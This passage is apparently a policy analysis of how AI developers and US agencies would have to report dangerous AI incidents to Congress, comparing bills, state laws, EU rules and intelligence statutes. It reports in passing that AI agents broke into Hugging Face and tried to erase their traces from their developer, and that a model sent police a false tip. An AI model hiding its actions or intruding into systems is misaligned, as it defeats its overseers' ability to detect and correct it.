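However, developers are not always the first to know about an incident. According to Carson, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to erase their traces so that OpenAI's engineers would not find out. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that Anthropic did not detect until late September. A seven-day limit that starts when the developer learns of an incident would not have begun in July. Moran's duty could make companies report known incidents sooner, but it would do little about those they miss.

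Supporters also argue that Congress is legislating without the information it needs. When Moran introduced the bill, his office complained in a press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, that the country had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". Claude Mythos Preview is a good example, because Congress learned about it piecemeal. The Hugging Face break-in is a weaker one. Both companies published accounts of it within days of each other, and two House members introduced their "kill switch" bill the same week, so confidential notice would have added little. Notice matters more when a danger would otherwise stay inside the company, such as a capability in an unreleased model, because there is no victim to report it.

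Keeping the list of recipients short is meant to make notice both fast and secret. Sending all 535 members of Congress a notice that describes an unrepaired software flaw would be reckless, but an official can reach ten people in a day. In February 2026, officials hand-delivered a top-secret complaint to the Gang of Eight, as The Republic reported, and the recipients had to return it after reading it. The complaint had been waiting since the previous May, but hand delivery did not cause that delay.

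That delay is relevant to the last part of the argument, that the executive branch can withhold a warning that it alone holds. The Reagan administration kept its arms sales to Iran from the intelligence committees for ten months. The White House's new channel for AI incidents leads only to the executive branch. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, the task force behind the channel, warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting.

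There is also some evidence from the Commerce Department. In June, administration officials told its AI testing centre to pause public reports on the models it reviewed, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. By November the centre had no permanent leader, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Some people told the AP that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre could use the money, since its budget is $10 million a year.

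When Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Secretary of Commerce in August, he asked about missing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, not about weapons, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack* (2026). The pause in publication does not prove that anyone hid a danger from Congress, but Khanna could ask about it only because CAISI had previously published such findings. If a developer sent Commerce a confidential report and the department kept quiet, there would be no gap in publication for him to notice.

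Moran's bill makes a member of the president's cabinet the only person with a duty to pass on a warning, which is an odd choice if the executive branch cannot be trusted to share one.

### If the Secretary decides that a risk is not imminent

Suppose a developer reports that an unreleased model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, but the weights are secure and nobody has misused the model. The potential harm is enormous, but a Secretary could reasonably conclude that it is neither imminent nor ongoing. The 48-hour limit would then not apply, and Congress would hear within 30 days or, on the literal reading, only if the developer filed a supplemental report. Moran's office described the 48-hour notice as covering evidence that a model can improve itself autonomously. The bill's text does not guarantee that, because the danger from self-improvement may not be imminent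 either.

The bill does not specify who decides whether a risk is imminent. In practice the Secretary would decide, without having to record the decision or tell anyone about it. The bill has no remedy for a failure to inform Congress, and its fines would not deter the Secretary, who imposes them.

Congress has used a similar relay for complaints by intelligence employees, and it has broken down despite having a stronger safeguard. An employee takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general of the intelligence community, a watchdog with some independence from the agencies. If the inspector general sends the complaint to the director of national intelligence, the director has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019).

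That opinion concerned a 2019 complaint that the inspector general considered urgent. The Justice Department concluded that the complaint did not meet the legal definition, so the director did not have to forward it (Schulz 2019, *OLC Issues an Opinion About the "Urgent Concern" Determination*). The director's office took the same position in its *Sept 13 Letter*. The law professor Stephen Vladeck objected that the statute "expressly leaves that call to the Inspector General", according to Law&Crime. He had the stronger argument about who should decide, but the seven-day period did not help Congress while the executive branch denied that it had begun. Under Moran's bill, a Secretary could withhold notice without even a contested legal opinion, because there is no inspector general to overrule.

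In the more recent case, an anonymous insider alleged in May 2025 that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had withheld classified information for political reasons. The Gang of Eight received the complaint on 2 February 2026. The inspector general's covering letter attributed the delay to several causes, including Gabbard's claim that her acting general counsel had never told her that she still had to provide security guidance, according to a letter released by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint* reported that she called the accusation that she had hidden the complaint "a blatant lie". Her explanation may be true, but an official who has to pass on a complaint can delay it through neglect as easily as through bad faith, and both leave Congress uninformed.

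Officials can also disagree in good faith about urgency. The inspector general who finally sent the complaint said he would not have judged it urgent but respected his predecessor's decision.

Once the complaint arrived, the leaders divided by party. The Republican heads of the two intelligence committees rejected it, while Democrats kept asking why it had taken eight months, according to PBS News' *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (2026). The vice chairman of the Senate committee and the ranking member of the House committee formally demanded answers in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). Moran's list omits both posts. The parties might respond to an AI notice with more unity, because a warning about a biological weapon is less partisan than an accusation against a member of the administration. But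 if the Secretary had delayed the notice, the administration's conduct would again be in question, and the minority would have more reason to press the issue.

The ten recipients probably could not enforce the relay in court. In 2020 a federal appeals court let members of a House committee sue under a law that entitles any seven of them to request information from agencies. The members later dropped the case, and the Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 2023, leaving open whether members can sue under that law.

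Better drafting would remove most of the Secretary's discretion. The text could require the Secretary to forward a copy of every report within 48 hours and to include a judgement about its urgency, rather than use that judgement to decide whether to send it. It could also require Commerce to confirm to the developer that Congress had received the report, so that at least one party outside the government would know if Congress had not.

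### Sending the notice straight to Congress

The simplest way to prevent a Secretary from holding up a notice is for the developer to send it directly to Congress. Moran's bill neither forbids nor requires this, and a company that has just reported an embarrassing failure to one part of the government may be reluctant to tell another.

The Constitution leaves room for such a duty. In McGrain v. Daugherty (1927), the Supreme Court held that Congress can compel private people to supply information it needs to legislate. Congress already makes lobbyists file with it directly. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, they register with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House. These officers check the filings and write to lobbyists who seem to have broken the rules. If a lobbyist does not respond adequately, the officers refer the matter to the federal prosecutor in Washington.

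Congress has to leave enforcement to the executive branch and the courts. The Supreme Court held in Buckley v. Valeo (1976) that a commission partly appointed by congressional leaders could gather information but could not enforce the law. In Bowsher v. Synar (1986), it barred Congress from giving executive power to an officer whom Congress could remove. Under INS v. Chadha (1983), Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congressional leaders could therefore receive a developer's warning, but they could not fine the developer for sending it late or order it to stop training the model.

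A developer might object that the duty violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. In 2009, a federal appeals court rejected a similar challenge to the lobbying rules. Requiring a confidential, factual report should be at least as easy to defend, though a court might be more sceptical if the law made companies give opinions about how dangerous their models were.

Direct notice would also avoid some of the long-running dispute between Congress and the president over secrecy. Presidents claim constitutional authority over classified information and can use that claim to justify telling Congress late or not at all. The claim is much weaker for a test result that a company produced on its own computers. It would be stronger if government testers had contributed classified findings, in which case the company could send the notice only through channels approved for classified material.

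The main drawback is that Congress could do little with the notice on its own. Commerce has technical staff, though too few, who can question a developer's account. The ten leaders' offices would have to judge that account without such help, and the company could present the facts in the most flattering way. If only Congress received the warning, nobody with the power to act immediately would know about it.

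Congress could use both routes by having the developer send the same report to Commerce and to the named leaders at the same time. Commerce would follow with its own assessment and any action it was taking, and the Attorney General would sue companies that failed to report. This would add little to the developer's work, since it would already have written the report. Enforcement would stay with the executive branch, as the Constitution requires, and Congress would get the warning even if the Secretary judged the risk too remote to mention.

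## The case for telling an executive agency and giving Congress a later summary

Under most AI reporting rules, a developer reports to an executive agency, the agency decides what to do, and the legislature gets only a summary later, usually once a year. California has a law of this kind, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and a House bill called the FRONTIER Act would apply the same design nationally.

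### Why an agency

The main argument is that an agency, unlike Congress, can act on a report at once if it has the right powers. It can also hire people who understand the reports. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that recent failures in AI testing came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. If so, the most useful reader of an incident report is a security engineer who can spot the mistake and warn other developers who are making it.

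An agency can also use secure systems to store a report about an unrepaired flaw, and show the report only to the staff who need it. Most members' own offices have no such systems.

A later summary would also spare legislators the raw first reports, which companies write before they know the cause. Some alarming incidents will turn out to be minor, and an agency can establish what happened before anyone in Congress reacts. Legislators may need patterns more than single events when they write laws. Hoefer points out that people can dismiss one strange event as an edge case, while a collection of reports can show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them.

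Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues made an earlier version of this case in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). They proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, to one another and to civil society, so that companies could manage risks better and policymakers could write better-targeted rules. At the time, an executive order by President Joe Biden required developers of the most powerful models to give the Commerce Department their safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could also revoke any new reporting channel that rests on a president's instructions, so supporters of the agency route have good reason to want a statute.

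Agencies are not fully ready for this work. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists severity scores for incidents as future work, so officials do not yet share a scale for separating serious reports from trivial ones. The argument also depends on the agency reaching its own conclusions, but staff at Commerce's AI testing centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

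### Reporting to Commerce under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill contains the core oversight provisions of the Great American AI Act draft but shortens the deadline for developers to report an incident from 15 days to 72 hours.

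The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, through a confidential channel that members of the public could also use. The duty would apply to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company would have 72 hours to report after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, has occurred. Congress set the same deadline in 2022 for reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

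If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Because the bill presents this as an exception to the 72-hour rule, it is unclear whether the company would still have to tell Commerce. Obernolte and Trahan presumably want both reports, and should state that in the bill.

A company that broke the reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million a day, so filing a week late could cost about $7 million, half as much as under the AI Incident Reporting Act.

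Large developers would also send the under secretary a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, unless they agreed on another schedule. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The summaries would give officials regular information about models that the public never sees.

If this information led the Secretary of Commerce to make a preliminary determination that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The Secretary could skip advance warning to the company if there was no time. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. A company that violated an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone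 who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. These powers are the best reason to send reports to Commerce first, because no congressional committee could do anything comparable.

However, unlike the Secretary under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the under secretary could not subpoena a company whose report was vague. The bill provides no money for the office beyond fees to cover the cost of registering large developers. The Senate normally confirms under secretaries, but the Secretary would appoint this one without its approval, so senators could not question the nominee at a confirmation hearing.

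### What would reach Congress

The under secretary would have to report to Congress and the president by 1 January 2028 and every year after that. Each report would contain anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents the office had reviewed, and would leave out anything that could compromise trade secrets, a developer's security, public safety or national security.

Suppose a developer's models broke into another company's systems in February 2028. Commerce would know within days of the developer finding out. Congress might not hear from the under secretary until the report due in January 2029, eleven months after the break-in, which would not name the developer. Since only a few companies train these models, officials might have to remove most of the useful detail to keep the developer anonymous.

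The annual report would also cover only incidents. A dangerous capability in a secure, unreleased model would probably not count as one, so Commerce would learn about it from a quarterly summary, and the bill would not require anyone to tell Congress.

The very largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside assessors. An assessor would have seven days to alert Commerce after determining that a new capability had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. These developers would publish redacted versions of their regular assessments, which members of Congress could read, but the bill does not require them to publish the alerts.

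Within three days of issuing an emergency order, the Secretary would have to send a copy, the reasons and any technical assessment to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Judiciary committee of each chamber. The material would have to be unclassified as far as practicable. This notice is better in some ways than the one in the AI Incident Reporting Act, because it is in writing and goes to whole committees, including their minority members.

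But if the Secretary read an alarming report and did nothing, the committees would receive no notice. Congress has the most reason to check a decision not to act, since an emergency order at least gives the company a reason to complain and becomes public once final.

The "kill switch" bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the same week could complicate this design, because it would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act would make Commerce's orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that section of the act. Unless Congress reconciled the two bills, one department could receive the reports while another claimed the power to act on them, which would undercut the main reason for reporting to an agency.

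### California, New York and Illinois

Much of the FRONTIER Act's reporting system comes from California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

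From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the California legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report every year. The law also lets the office or the state attorney general pass individual incident reports to the legislature, after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. Neither has to do so, but the option makes clear that legislators are legitimate recipients. The federal bill has no equivalent.

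New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must issue annual reports. Like California's law, it does not require officials to tell legislators about an incident when it happens.

The FRONTIER Act would override state rules that require developers to report AI incidents. Its sponsors list SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would displace. California's legislators could therefore lose their annual report soon after receiving the first one, and the bill would give them no replacement.

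### The White House demand

The executive branch has also asked for reports without waiting for Congress to pass a law. When Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications in October 2026, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Gold described this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

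The demand appears to have little legal force of its own. Officials generally need a statute, or a regulation based on one, to make a private company report something, and the task force's statement cited neither. It mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the developers, apparently the accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding", as Stan reported. When the White House announced the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Curi and colleagues noted that the task force did not say how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

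Companies may report incidents even if no law requires them to. The Commerce Department has already used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, and Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. A developer that hid an incident from these officials would be taking a considerable risk.

At a task force meeting on 12 November, officials discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cited Reuters. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* instead describes officials urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report incidents. Emergent is a software company and the weaker source, but both accounts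 describe officials trying to encourage voluntary reports. This suggests that the officials do not expect the October demand to be enough.

Emil Michael, a defence official, is designing a reporting process that is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards). Developers can also report to NIST, NSA and CISA. The voluntary practices that those agencies published in October include "Notify Government", and Hoefer describes channels for telling them about incidents and near misses.

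In its statement, the task force told Anthropic to be fully transparent with "the entities involved and the public" and told all companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. The statement did not mention Congress. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, is also the director of national intelligence, but his duty to inform the intelligence committees probably does not cover a company's report about its own model.

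Congress can read what companies publish, but those accounts may leave out what it most needs to know. Anthropic published an account of several incidents on the day of the White House statement, but according to Curi and colleagues, it did not go into detail about the other government agencies involved. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October, at least a week later. If a 72-hour rule had covered these incidents, Anthropic would have missed the deadline.

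### The European Union

Under the European Union's binding rules, reports also go to the executive. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. A code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

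Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets the test. The Commission can therefore learn that a powerful model exists before anything goes wrong, although it cannot tell from the amount of computing what the model can do.

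Under the Act, none of these notices go to the European Parliament. The Parliament receives the Commission's periodic reviews of the law and can question the Commission at other times.

### How the reporting routes compare

| Measure | Who receives the developer's report | Time limit for the developer | What legislators get |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general who opt in | 72 hours for incidents; normally every 3 months for internal risks | Anonymised annual report on incidents from January 2028; emergency orders within 3 days |
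| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days, or less if the risk is imminent or ongoing | Notice to ten office-holders, within 48 hours if the risk is imminent or ongoing |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual report from January 2027; individual reports if officials choose to share them |
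| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual reports |
| White House demand | Executive branch, through a process still in design | "Immediately" | Nothing specified |
| EU AI Act | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Periodic reviews of the law |

### Reports that a state attorney general could see and Congress could not

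The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports that developers send to Commerce, apparently including the quarterly summaries of internal risk. Congress would get only the annual report. The attorney general of a state with no AI companies could therefore read about a loss of control at a California developer months before the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee learned of it.

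Defenders of the bill can reply that attorneys general would need the reports to help enforce the law. An attorney general who opted in could sue a developer for fines or seek a court order making it comply, and it is hard to prove that a report was late or incomplete without seeing it. Giving them the reports also offers states something in return for losing their own reporting rules. Congress does not bring enforcement cases, and if its committees want more than the annual summary, they can ask Commerce. The bill does not forbid the under secretary from telling them.

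This is a good reason to include attorneys general but not to leave out Congress, which oversees the department that would receive the reports. A committee cannot ask for a particular report unless it suspects the report exists. Even then, the under secretary might refuse by citing the bill's requirement to limit access to personnel with "a specific need to know".

The secrecy argument is also much weaker once the bill allows up to fifty state offices to receive the reports. If Commerce can send them securely to an attorney general's office in every state, it can send them to the chairs and ranking members of four congressional committees.

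Obernolte and Trahan could fix this by letting the committees that would receive emergency orders choose to also receive the incident reports. Congress could also include such a rule in the broader AI safety legislation that three House members outlined in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

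## The case for a duty on government agencies that find or use dangerous AI

The AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act mainly cover what developers know. Apart from the FRONTIER Act's notice of emergency orders, neither would require a government agency to tell Congress what it finds by testing a model itself or how it uses one.

Agencies are likely to discover more dangerous AI capabilities than they used to. In June 2026 the Trump administration signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, as Lau, Frame and Lennett reported in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). According to Legis1, the order created a 30-day review window before release and a classified benchmarking process to determine which models it covers. In August the Cato Institute (2026), citing Axios, wrote that the White House would not publish its updated framework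 for these tests. If a test shows officials that a model can help someone shut down a power grid, Congress may not find out.

### Deeks's "double black box"

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former National Security Council lawyer, wants Congress to regulate how agencies use AI in secret. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she notes that classification already hides national security decisions from most of the people who might check them. AI adds a second layer, because even the officials who rely on a system's recommendation often cannot tell how the system reached it. Deeks calls the combination a "double black box".

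This makes oversight harder. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book on the subject, gives some of her examples. Legislators may not know how much autonomy a weapon had, why it failed, or whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks also worries that American and foreign cyber tools could attack each other and quickly escalate to an armed conflict that no human decided to start.

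### A framework statute modelled on covert action

Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposed a law with much the same structure as the covert action statute. It would cover AI tools that could:

- start an armed conflict, or use nuclear weapons, autonomously
- use physical force autonomously
- lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people
- cause dangerous international tension if adversaries discovered them.

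Her general test is whether a tool poses a significant risk of killing people, or whether a leak about it could foreseeably do serious harm to America's diplomatic or military relations. Congress used similar factors in 2010 to describe significant changes to covert action.

The president would have to sign an "AI Determination" to authorise such a tool. This would briefly describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and state the president's conclusion that its use was lawful and necessary for national security. The president would also have to conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks, which a covert action finding does not require. Deeks would require the president to notify certain committees only "within a short period of time" after signing, whereas the covert action law normally requires notice before an operation starts. Congress could then require the president to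 keep the committees fully and currently informed, including about significant failures and changes in how agencies used the tool.

Deeks would let Congress adjust most of this. If presidential approval proved too slow, Cabinet-level officials could sign for their own agencies. The military and the intelligence agencies might need separate statutes, since they have different missions and answer to different committees.

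Deeks would copy the covert action law mainly because it makes the president personally answerable for risky secret decisions and lets a few outsiders question them. The law also led several administrations to set up a group of lawyers from different agencies to review draft findings, and she expects an AI statute to prompt something similar. The comparison fits an autonomous cyber weapon well, which, like a covert operation, could provoke retaliation against the United States if another country discovered it.

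If Congress cannot agree on a full framework, Deeks would settle for a law requiring the executive branch to report on its use of AI in national security.

### Objections to the analogy

Patel's main doubt is that notice laws are designed for separate, identifiable actions. The president approves a covert operation on a particular day, but an AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run all the time, so Congress would have to specify which of the system's decisions or incidents to report. Deeks's design partly avoids this problem, because the president would approve a tool and its use, not each recommendation it made.

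Agencies would still struggle to decide which updates to report, because developers release new versions of their models every few months and any of them might count as a significant change. The committees would soon stop reading the notices if agencies reported every update, but if agencies reported only a few, the committees might think they understood a system that had since become much more capable.

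Patel also asks whether members and their staff have the expertise to evaluate what they would receive. Deeks accepts that Congress has too few staff and too little expertise, and suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent staff. The proposal has a precedent in the joint committee on atomic energy that Congress created in 1946. But more staff would not make members want to act, and Deeks acknowledges that members of both parties may have little interest in slowing down AI they consider essential to competing with China.

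LawAI, a legal research organisation, proposes a stronger rule. Congress would designate some government uses of AI as "Protected Use Cases", and agencies would need its affirmative approval before deploying AI in them. Under the covert action law, the committees can object to an operation but cannot block it. Requiring approval would let Congress block a deployment, but agencies would have to wait for a body that often takes months to pass uncontroversial bills.

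Deeks's proposal has a more basic limit as an answer to dangerous capabilities, because it applies only when the government decides to use a tool. If an agency found that a commercial model could help design a pathogen but did not want to use the model, the proposal would not require it to sign or report anything.

### Does intelligence law cover a discovery?

Agencies must already tell the intelligence committees about any "significant anticipated intelligence activity" and any significant intelligence failure. The statute defines neither term, but the intelligence community's directive on congressional notification gives examples. Significant activities include those likely to have a major impact on national security interests, and collection techniques that differ significantly from earlier ones. Failures include large losses of classified information, the breakdown of a collection system,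 and analytical errors serious enough to affect policy.

If the NSA tested an American company's model and found that it could help a novice make a nerve agent, the discovery would probably count as neither an anticipated activity nor a failure. The NSA would not be planning to do anything with the capability, and the test would have worked.

The NSA would still have its general duty to keep the committees fully and currently informed of its intelligence activities. Read broadly, that duty would cover the testing programme and its most important results, but on a narrow reading the test would count as technical help for a company rather than an intelligence activity. General Rudd, the head of the NSA, told the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee about Claude Mythos Preview, but this does not show that he was required to.

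The narrow reading may become easier to defend. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), section 609 of that bill would limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Five Republican senators said they wanted to stop agencies from drifting into purely domestic work. They did not mention AI testing, but a lawyer could argue that testing an American model is not intelligence work if no foreign power is involved.

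Using a model is different from discovering what it can do. If the NSA planned to use a model to break into foreign networks in a way the agency had never tried, that would be a significant anticipated activity. If a model the NSA had deployed leaked a large amount of classified material, that would be a significant failure.

The Commerce Department's testing centre is not part of the intelligence community, so these duties generally do not apply to it, though they could if it ran a test on behalf of an intelligence agency. Apart from that exception, whether Congress had any legal claim to hear about the nerve agent result would depend on which agency ran the test.

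Commerce can also act on what it learns. According to War on the Rocks, it told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that no foreign person could use the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence, and Anthropic concluded that it had to shut them down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants mandatory disclosures when the executive branch restricts a model, and perhaps a way for Congress to override the restriction. Under such disclosures, as under the FRONTIER Act's notice of emergency orders, Congress would learn only about dangers that officials acted on.

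### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The government already has a procedure for handling one kind of dangerous discovery, an unknown software flaw. An agency that finds one can tell the software's maker, who will probably fix it, or keep it secret and use it for spying. Agencies decide between these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the interests at stake.

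The government published the current rules in November 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw not publicly known submits it to the NSA, which provides the secretariat. The NSA alerts the other participating agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their work. Experts from the affected agencies then try to agree on what to do.

A board of officials from agencies including the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the CIA makes the decision. Its members weigh the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against the number of people who rely on the software and the chance that an adversary will find the same flaw. They vote if they cannot agree, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year. The rules exempt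 from this process flaws covered by agreements with foreign or private partners and those involved in certain sensitive operations.

Congress mostly gets numbers. A 2019 law requires the director of national intelligence to send the intelligence committees an annual classified report on how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they disclosed to makers, and how many they excluded from review. An unclassified appendix gives the number disclosed and how many of those the makers are known to have fixed. The first appendix to become public, for 2023, reported 39 disclosures. The law does not require anyone to tell the committees about a particular flaw, however dangerous.

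AI strains this system in two ways. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, too many for any board to debate one at a time. AI models also have weaknesses of their own, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that make them ignore their safeguards. The 2017 rules exclude the misuse of a device's available features, and an agency could argue that this exclusion covers jailbreaks.

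### The 2027 intelligence bills

Congress could address some of these gaps in its annual intelligence bill. Title VII of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, deals entirely with AI.

| Section | What it requires | What the intelligence committees would receive |
|---|---|---|
| 701 | A three-year NSA pilot programme to share threat intelligence with AI companies | One report, at least 90 days before the pilot ends |
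| 702 | A review of AI used to support lethal targeting | One report within 180 days |
| 703 | Tracking of security incidents in agencies' AI systems, and policies on AI agents | Nothing new |
| 704 | An NSA test-bed for outside researchers | Nothing new |
| 705 | Reports on planned novel uses of AI | A classified report within 90 days, then every 180 days until October 2032 |
| 706 | Labels on AI outputs used in targeting | Nothing new |
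| 707 and 708 | Research on accidental escalation and on hostile AI systems | A briefing on each within 180 days |
| 709 | Risk assessments of AI exports and international AI agreements | Each assessment, at least 90 days before the licence or agreement |
| 710 | A review of how the Vulnerabilities Equities Process handles AI | One report and one briefing within 90 days |
| 711 | Limits on models that have generated child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | Notice within 7 days if an agency certifies safeguards or waives the ban |

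Section 705 is the closest to Deeks's proposal. The director of national intelligence would have to describe each novel use an agency was considering for the coming year, including its risks, the tests done so far and the planned safeguards. A use would be novel if the capability was missing from the agency's inventory of AI uses, if the use broke a restriction in the inventory, or if executive branch policy classed it as "high-impact". But the president would not have to approve anything, and the section covers only intelligence agencies, so it would exclude most military uses. The executive branch could also shorten the reports by narrowing its own definition of "high-impact".

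The wording would also let an agency leave a new use unreported if it conceived and began the use between reports, because it would no longer be "considering" the use when the next report was due. The committee could close this gap by also requiring agencies to report uses that have already begun.

Section 703 would require only internal tracking. The intelligence community's chief AI officer would have 180 days to set up a process for recording incidents that compromised the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an agency's AI systems. This wording describes attacks on an AI system better than attacks by one, so if an agency's own AI agent broke into a company's network, as OpenAI's models did, the agency might not have to record it. The section also calls for the director to consider policies for detecting unexpected behaviour by AI agents, but it would not require anyone to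 report that behaviour to Congress.

It is unclear who would do the tracking. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that no statute creates the post of chief AI officer for the intelligence community, and that it was uncertain whether anyone held it.

Under section 704, the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would give outside researchers a secure place to study AI models, including unreleased ones if the developer agreed. The centre would use the test results to give developers security guidance. The section does not mention telling the committees about the results, even if they revealed a capability as serious as those of Mythos Preview.

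Section 710 would give the NSA 90 days to evaluate whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process can handle weaknesses in AI systems, including ways around a model's safeguards. The NSA would have to consider whether including these weaknesses would overwhelm companies with notices. If the process proved inadequate and the weaknesses deserved review, the NSA would have 30 days to create a way to review them. It would also brief the committees on how many ordinary software flaws AI was finding. This information would be useful, but the committees would get it only once, and the yearly reports would stay the same.

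Title VII's shortest deadline, seven days, applies to agencies that want to keep using a model that has produced illegal or abusive images. The committee was therefore willing to ask for quick notice of some AI problems, but not of those involving weapons or hacking.

Section 306 might do more to help an agency employee who believed that superiors were hiding a dangerous finding. It would give inspectors general seven days to provide security guidance to a whistleblower who planned to contact the intelligence committees. The lack of such guidance helped delay the complaint against Tulsi Gabbard. Senator Ron Wyden welcomed this provision but voted against the bill. He called the bill "a dramatic retreat" from congressional oversight, partly because it would end Senate confirmation for several senior intelligence posts.

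The House has its own bill, H.R. 9624, introduced on 9 July (U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)). According to the House Intelligence Committee (2026), the bill would increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber work, expand the NSA's AI security centre and strengthen requirements for sharing information on AI threats and safety. It would also create the chief AI officer's post in law, which would help make the Senate's section 703 workable. The committee's summary does not mention a duty to notify Congress of dangerous capabilities.

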